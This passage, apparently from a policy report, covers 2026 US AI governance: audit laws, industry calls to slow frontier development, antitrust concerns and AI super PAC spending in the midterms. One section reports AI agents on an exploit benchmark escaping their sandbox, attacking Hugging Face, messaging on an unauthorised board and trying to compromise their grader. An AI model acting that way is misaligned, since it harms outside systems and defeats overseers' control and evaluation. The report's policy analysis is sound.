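It is harder to show that division among researchers caused the later laws to be cut back. New York seems to have had no public fight between experts on the scale of the one over SB 1047, yet the governor cut the state's bill back to roughly the level of California's SB 53. Her wish for clearer duties that matched California's explains this more directly. Industry lobbying may also have contributed, although the public record doesn't show how much. California left compulsory audits out of SB 53 after a group with members and reviewers from opposing camps had called third-party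 assessment "essential". Division can't fully account for that omission, but the group did not propose a general audit requirement, and doubts about the quality of auditors gave legislators a defensible reason to wait.

In 2026, within a year of SB 53, Illinois brought back audits, which had been lost with SB 1047. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the Illinois law. This fits the view that the modest laws were a first step, and suggests that the compromise did not make the lighter rules permanent. The compromise may even have made stronger rules easier to pass by giving Illinois a tested model to build on.

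The content of the audits supports the more sceptical reading. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with a law that required reasonable care and barred unreasonably risky releases. The Illinois audits mainly check whether a company followed its own plan. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and another promises to test "where appropriate". An auditor should report a breach if the first developer skips a single test, but the second might skip every test and still pass. Such audits can catch broken promises, but they may also encourage companies to promise less.

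California regulated auditors for frontier models but left the audits voluntary. On 10 September, a day after signing the auditing bills, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. So the state was willing to compel audits where products already on sale endangered children, one of the present harms that the ethics camp wants the law to address, but it was more hesitant about the catastrophic risks over which researchers had fought. This contrast also fits the view that disagreement about catastrophe weakened the law on frontier audits, though child safety is politically easier and SB 53 already covered frontier developers in other ways.

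On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines in the two auditing laws by about a year and convened a new expert group to recommend ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws. Mondaq reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". The order doesn't impose either measure on companies, but it put a form of shutdown control back on the state's agenda two years after the veto.

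## How did the 2026 calls for a slowdown redraw the camps?

Six days before Newsom signed that order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to improve their most capable models more slowly. Within two days the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed, at least in general terms. The public argument, which had mostly been about whether advanced AI was dangerous enough to regulate, was now also about who should control the pace of AI development. Accelerationists, defenders of open models and smaller AI companies all opposed a slowdown that the largest laboratories would help to design. The safety camp split between people who wanted to slow development and people who wanted to stop it.

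### The July break-in

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal issues, describes the scale of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents, most of them using an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Other companies, including Anthropic, disclosed similar but less severe incidents.

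Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But the agents had pursued a goal by means their developer did not want. Until then, this had mostly been a prediction made by the safety camp. A sceptic could still blame careless containment. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks it hardly matters politically whether the cause was uncontrollable AI or ordinary negligence. Either explanation is a reason to let outsiders inspect the laboratories, the part of Amodei's plan that later won the widest support.

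### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Their stated reason was that companies might soon automate AI research, and AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. The letter didn't mention the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't be the only cause of the realignment.

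Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Their number soon rose from 1,134 to 1,171. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google's head of AI safety, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Amodei's signature marked a change, since he had not signed the 2023 pause letter, though this time he was not agreeing to stop anything.

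Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that the United States could regulate the pace of AI development at home before seeking international agreement.

### Amodei's three steps

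In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his proposal of 12 September. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

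He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He wrote that current models are better subjects, and that the risk could fall greatly if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two to study them. He was not proposing to halt training.

Amodei's first step was to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with the same continuing access as employees. They would report incidents, check whether the company followed its own safety practices, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

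Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight suggests one possible limit. If a model could exploit software flaws unaided at a certain rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before training it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit their computing power or their use of AI in AI research. Amodei considered regulation the most effective method, according to a quotation in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

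The last step was agreement between governments, including China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modelled on the American-Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles. The article points out that this limit would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

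Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so he was asking the United States to slow down while protecting its lead. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chip controls could give the United States time to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer of an agreement.

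### Why competitors can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing and agreements that do nothing but restrict output. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. An agreement among AI companies to improve their products more slowly could look like a restriction of output, and the law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety motive would be unlikely to save it if a court treated it as the kind condemned outright. The companies would take less legal risk by doing safety research together while each set its own timetable, but any of them could then race ahead.

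*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four schemes in which developers stop work when tests reveal dangerous abilities, and it names antitrust law as an obstacle. In the fourth scheme, the law requires the tests and the pause, so companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with competitors. They would therefore need an antitrust waiver mainly for voluntary pauses.

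Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of Amodei's plan within hours. Altman did not think companies had to wait for an exemption before starting, and embedded evaluators don't require one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse".

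In September, four consumers filed a federal lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes their claim that the companies made an illegal deal to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to paid subscriptions. The consumers would need to prove that a deal existed. Executives can publicly support the same idea without making a deal, and each company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down.

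### For, against and doubtful

Most of the positions in the table come from Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* and The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. Musk's qualification comes from Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

| Who | Position | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For | OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and competition doesn't justify recklessness |
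| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | For | Research probably won't slow, but companies can withhold new abilities from the public |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For | Agreed on a slower pace, having proposed shared testing in July |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | For, with a condition | A handful of companies must not control the process |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against a coordinated slowdown | Customers and the threat of lawsuits already push companies towards safety |
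| David Sacks, adviser to Trump | Against regulation | Companies can slow down whenever they like |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against regulation | Companies should make products safe before release without new laws |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | Against | The largest companies would form a cartel and dictate rules to the rest |
| Bill Gurley, venture capitalist | Doubtful | The companies must not write the rules or know the regulators |
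| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Doubtful | A few laboratories can't solve safety behind closed doors |
| Donald Trump | Against | The fears are a "hoax", and a slowdown would help China |

Several opponents accept that a company should sometimes slow down. Sacks supported the companies' own plans to do so, and Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model from April to September for safety reasons. The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang thought companies should slow their work if they believed their systems were becoming uncontrollable. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, backed independent evaluation but objected to letting established laboratories control the frontier. These opponents mainly object to companies coordinating a slowdown or the state forcing one.

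Sacks's argument that companies can simply stop doesn't address the pressure on each company not to slow down alone, which *Pacing the Frontier* describes. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, also said that developers were free to slow down, but added that their competitors wouldn't, which is close to the signatories' own case for coordination. Liability helps only if a company expects to pay for the harm it does, and few could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears.

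Smaller laboratories fear that a slowdown would make the leaders' advantage permanent. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer of open-source AI tools backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said an industry-wide freeze would let the strongest existing model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, made a similar objection. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that locked-out competitors might have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

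The strength of this objection depends on whom the limit covers. If every developer stops for six weeks, a laboratory six months behind stays six months behind, but if only the leaders stop, the gap shrinks to about four and a half months. Amodei later said that his proposed law should cover only frontier companies, which would help smaller ones catch up. But a laboratory that caught up would come under the same limit, so it might still be unable to overtake the leaders.

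Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, claims to take no money from AI companies. The American Conservative says some of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. That tie is indirect, but the magazine also says Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. This example is more serious because an evaluator with a contract that large has a reason to keep its client happy. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the evaluators itself.

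In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but concludes that the industry should not be trusted to police itself. Objections to company control therefore came both from people who wanted stronger public regulation and from people who wanted none.

### Slow down or stop?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 9 September he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Josh Engels, who had left Google DeepMind in August, also warned that nobody knew how to make AI safe enough to improve itself. Coxon's accusation was awkward for Amodei because it grouped Anthropic, the company best known for caution, with its competitors.

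David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier development. Susan Rice, the former national security adviser who had signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, wanted a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models, to last until both governments could ensure that AI would not escape human control.

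In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. His earlier argument about studying current models only weakly supports rejecting a pause, since researchers could keep studying them during a moratorium.

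The argument about authoritarian states applies only to a one-sided pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and Krueger disagree about what governments can achieve, and if not, they disagree about whether anyone can build such systems safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks it can be done safely.

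The length of the delay also divides them. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that the driver needs to stop and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models lie ahead once self-improvement takes off, so the waiting periods would total 84 days.

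Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation of models. Over six generations, the waits would add up to 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or so he asked for in September. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait. Even so, Häggström's criticism applies much better to what Anthropic has done than to what Amodei wants from Congress.

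### Belief or market position?

A company's place in the market explains much of the pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic, which in Alberto's judgment dominate the frontier, both support pacing. Cohere, Perplexity and Bellamy's institute are trying to catch up and are suspicious of pacing. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need for training. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his first essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second. Investors may have expected the restrictions to protect Anthropic, or they may have liked its work on security. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

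OpenAI looks like a difficult case because it signed the companies' letter in favour of open weights in July, then endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within days. The two positions are compatible as long as open models trail the frontier. They would conflict if an open model became good enough to automate AI research, since nobody could then slow down the people who had downloaded it. OpenAI also gave up as little by endorsing *Pacing the Frontier* as it had by signing the open-weight letter, because the endorsement didn't bind it to delay a model. Either a sincere company or a calculating one could have signed both, so the case doesn't favour either explanation.

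The market explanation fits Musk less well. If Alberto is right about who leads, Musk's company is behind, yet he supported Amodei. But he also predicted that research would not slow, so his support committed him to very little.

Even colleagues with the same commercial interest reached different positions. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk signed *Pacing the Frontier*, while Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. At Microsoft, Nadella backed deliberate pacing, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, was wary of imposing things on other companies and preferred enforceable standards. These disagreements are milder than they sound, since *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the option to slow down. Schulman signed although he worked at a start-up, and he hoped laboratories would begin designing the mechanisms before the government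 did.

Coxon and Engels publicly criticised companies they had worked for, and Krueger is a university researcher, so their beliefs about risk explain their positions better than any employer's interest does. A company's market position seems to predict its chief executive's opinions about coordination and regulation better than it predicts their opinions about danger. Most of this evidence comes from public statements by well-known people, and executives have reasons to choose their words carefully. No survey seems to have compared researchers' beliefs with their employers' interests since September.

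### From October to December

Agreement on a slower pace did not produce an agreed limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and it stresses how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to accept one. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan.

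In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity to set a limit on AI training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a lower score is better. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain score until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, notes that people in the industry were alarmed at the time by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and by a report on AI speeding up AI research.

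Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), a business blog's summary, gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Standard perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must use another scale. One number is easier to compare than a list of dangerous abilities, but Pachocki concedes that new reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. He did not propose an initial threshold, and companies would need outside auditors before they could trust one another's figures.

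Amodei's second essay moved the emphasis from voluntary coordination to law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the duties he wants Congress to impose on frontier companies:

1. They would assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
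3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
5. A qualified agency could stop models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

This goes well beyond any of the state laws. It also departs sharply from Anthropic's position in 2024, when the company asked California not to fine companies for inadequate safety plans before any harm occurred. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the plan's weak point because Amodei says so little about controlling officials who could shut AI down. Courts and expiry dates could limit such powers, but the objection applies more strongly to this plan than to a law that only requires reports.

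Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

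OpenAI published its own statement the same day. It proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improved. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humanity lose control over its future. OpenAI also said that pausing training in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

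The evaluators have arrived, but with less access than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition has also continued. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, while Anthropic had not yet begun training its next one.

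## How did the dispute become organised money in elections?

By September 2026, when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman agreed that AI development should slow down, Anthropic had been funding the political network Public First for months, and OpenAI's president had been funding its rival, Leading the Future. Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Public First wants stricter rules and has fought attempts to override state laws. Both work mainly through super PACs, which may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. Their money turned one Manhattan primary into a national test of AI politics. Elsewhere it often went to candidates who were likely to win anyway, and some of the advertisements it paid for never mentioned AI.

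### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), federal records show that the group received $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also lists as backers Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI software company Perplexity.

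The network's stated aim is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, deny opposing all regulation. They pass money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, runs advertisements supporting a national standard and does not have to disclose its donors.

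Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First later in 2025 (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It too has an arm for each party, alongside a non-profit called Public First Action. Anthropic has given the non-profit at least $40 million, and Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its gift on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The gift can still support campaigns indirectly, because the non-profit can spend it on public education and keep more of its other donations for elections.

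Public First Action keeps its donor list private. Carson told CNBC that it includes employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, a claim outsiders can't check.

The networks' fundraising totals differ by source. Leading the Future announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its main super PAC had reported only $75.8 million in receipts to the federal election authorities by the end of June. The announced sum included pledges, and at least one large donor later broke his pledge.

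### OpenAI's researchers against their president

OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity and that the company doesn't direct Leading the Future. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the people who advised on setting up the network. The head of Build American AI also told a Transformer reporter that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved.

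Some of the company's researchers objected to the connection and questioned Lehane at a tense meeting in May 2026. Several then gave money to the other side. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future. Almost all of it came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had worked on reducing AI's harms to society. He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. He gave at least $428,000 in total, including gifts to another super PAC and three candidates.

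The seven employees' gifts came to less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given Leading the Future, but their complaints inside the company may have mattered more. The Brockmans had promised the network $50 million in all, but in late September Greg Brockman told staff that he and his co-donor had no plans to give the second half, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He called the super PAC "so much of a distraction for people here" in an internal message, quoted from The New York Times in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*.

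In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) uses internal Slack messages to argue that staff pressure led Brockman to decide against donating again. Brockman's own words support that explanation, although progressive politicians had also been attacking the donation. He added "at this time", which left open the possibility of a later donation. Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not donate again either.

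### The race for Manhattan

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on safety plans and incident reports. He entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025, and a month later Leading the Future made him its first target. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was nowhere near the front of the field at the time. An early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation.

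Federal filings show that Leading the Future's network spent a little over $8 million against him. His supporters spent more than twice as much, including about $15 million from Public First and $3.3 million from the crypto investor Chris Larsen's super PAC. Published figures for combined spending by both sides range from $27 million to more than $29 million, partly because they include different committees.

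Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. No AI network had spent heavily on him, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had given $10 million to his side. In his victory speech, which Rogelberg (2026) quotes in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

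Both sides had reason to be disappointed, because Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores but not his policy, and Public First had failed to get him elected. Bores said that his opponents had tried to frighten people and had instead learned how ready people were to push back. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 1047, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Vlasto claimed no credit for the defeat and said only that his group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework.

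Polls from March give Calvin's account some support. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Public First's poll put Bores first with 20%, while polls for Leading the Future and a rival candidate both had him on 11%. Whichever poll is right, he clearly gained ground afterwards. But by June he had benefited from some $19 million of friendly advertising, so the backlash against the attacks can't explain his rise by itself. It is also impossible to tell from this race what the attacks achieved, because nobody knows how he would have done without money from either side.

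By then Leading the Future supported the weakened version of the RAISE Act that became law. According to CNBC, the network kept attacking Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

### The November results

In the midterm elections of 3 November, Leading the Future's candidates won more often, while Public First could point to the more striking victories. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, with two of the 48 races still uncalled. Public First backed 17 and saw ten elected. The spending figures published around the election measure different things:

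| Sum | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First's midterm spending | The group's own count |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's midterm spending | A press figure with no stated source |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races | The writer Molly White's tracker |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, in primaries | Federal filings |
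| $52.6 million | Both networks, in seats unlikely to change party, by late September | The New York Times' count from federal filings |

The first two sums total $117 million, well above the tracker's $79 million. The groups' activities outside congressional races probably explain part of the gap. Leading the Future, for instance, spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

The networks spent $50.7 million in primaries. Sledge attributes $21.3 million of that, or 42%, to the Bores race, a fierce primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. They spent far less on the general election, and in the week before the vote only about 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

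Leading the Future's largest late bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina and President Trump's choice for the race. American Mission and a new, closely linked super PAC called Building the Future spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each.

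Public First's best-known winners were Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* says that Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Wiener's bills dealt with catastrophe, while Colorado's 2024 law was mainly about discrimination by AI systems, which is closer to the ethics camp's priorities.

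Party seems to explain the results better than candidates' positions on AI do. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Carson called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but several Republicans his own network supported also lost.

### Why win rates say little about influence

A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Her clearest example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

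There could be a similar pattern behind Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48. If 40 of its candidates had been certain to win, it would have needed only one victory in the other eight races to reach that total. The actual races weren't so clearly divided, but it did back many front-runners. In Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, Leading the Future described its support for Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, as "standing behind proven legislative champions".

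Money given to a sure winner can still buy access. Obernolte and others like him will be in Congress when it writes AI laws, and they know who helped them. But this help does not guarantee their agreement. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, later backed state AI regulation that the network's funders opposed.

The money may also work by frightening politicians who never become targets. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were sending other politicians a message. Leading the Future's was that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First's was that it would help those people. If the threat worked, its main effect would be to stop politicians from introducing bills, which election results wouldn't show.

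The evidence so far suggests that the threat was weak. Illinois legislators voted for compulsory audits in May, six months after Leading the Future had singled out Bores. In Utah, the White House pressed the Republican Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill, and he campaigned against AI money. He won his state Senate contest on the day that Bores lost. But these are state politicians, and members of Congress have more to fear from a network that concentrates on federal races.

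Opponents of regulation also need fewer political allies than its supporters do. A bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto, and opponents can stop or weaken it at any stage. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, told reporters after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### What voters said about AI

Public unease about AI was clear by November. Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. In March, 57% had told NBC that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, although the questions differed. Exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count.

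These results don't show that AI decided the election, because a voter can call many issues a major factor without having to choose between them. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th, even though its importance had grown more than that of any other issue. Cyberattacks and the arguments over data centres may have raised its importance further by November, but much of the difference between the results could come from asking people about AI alone rather than alongside other issues.

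The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that the cost of living and a war in Iran had angered voters. A single exit poll, taken after people have voted, can't separate AI's effect from these factors, because that would require comparing otherwise similar voters, or similar candidates who took different positions on AI.

The polls also don't show what kind of regulation voters want. Someone who expects AI to do harm may be thinking of electricity bills, jobs, children's chatbots or extinction. The 56% figure covers both AI and data centres, so it mixes a dispute about land, water and power with one about what models might do. A legislator could reasonably read it as a warning against looking too friendly to the industry, but not as support for testing frontier models before release.

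### A researchers' dispute or a contest between companies?

The networks' advertisements often did not mention the researchers' disagreement. American Mission spent about $372,000 on one that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). A super PAC that opposes AI rules has little reason to explain the researchers' arguments if it can win votes more easily by praising a candidate's loyalty to Trump.

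The networks also differ less on policy than the camps do. Both networks accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They disagree mainly over preemption, though Carson told CNBC that he could accept it as part of a comprehensive federal law. White told the broadcaster NPR that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The open-model and ethics camps seem to have had no network of comparable size, so they had little control over how the campaigns presented the issue.

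At least some of the money came from people acting on the beliefs that divide the field. OpenAI's own researchers gave money to oppose their company's president, which a contest between two companies doesn't explain. Kovacevich also traces Leading the Future's creation to Anthropic's support for state laws after SB 1047, a bill that came from the safety camp. The researchers' dispute helped to start the spending, though companies and investors then supplied most of the money.

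The campaigns took up only part of that dispute. They asked candidates whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, but largely left out how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can control a more capable system. Researchers who agree about those risks can still disagree about federal preemption of state laws, since a strict federal law might protect people better than weak state laws. Candidates elected to Congress with either network's help have therefore often taken a public position on who should write the rules without having to say what the rules should require.

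## Why has Congress not passed a frontier AI safety law?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no binding safety law for frontier models, mainly because its members couldn't agree on whether federal rules should replace state laws. The AI industry and many Republican leaders wanted them to, while many Democrats, state officials from both parties and much of the safety camp wanted states to remain free to pass stricter ones. Negotiators came much closer to agreeing on what to require of the largest developers.

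### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who works on catastrophic risk, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have displaced all state laws aimed specifically at AI and put almost nothing in their place.

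The moratorium's opponents had little in common. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to oppose it. Child-safety groups, musicians and Steve Bannon campaigned against it, and Dario Amodei called it too blunt. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

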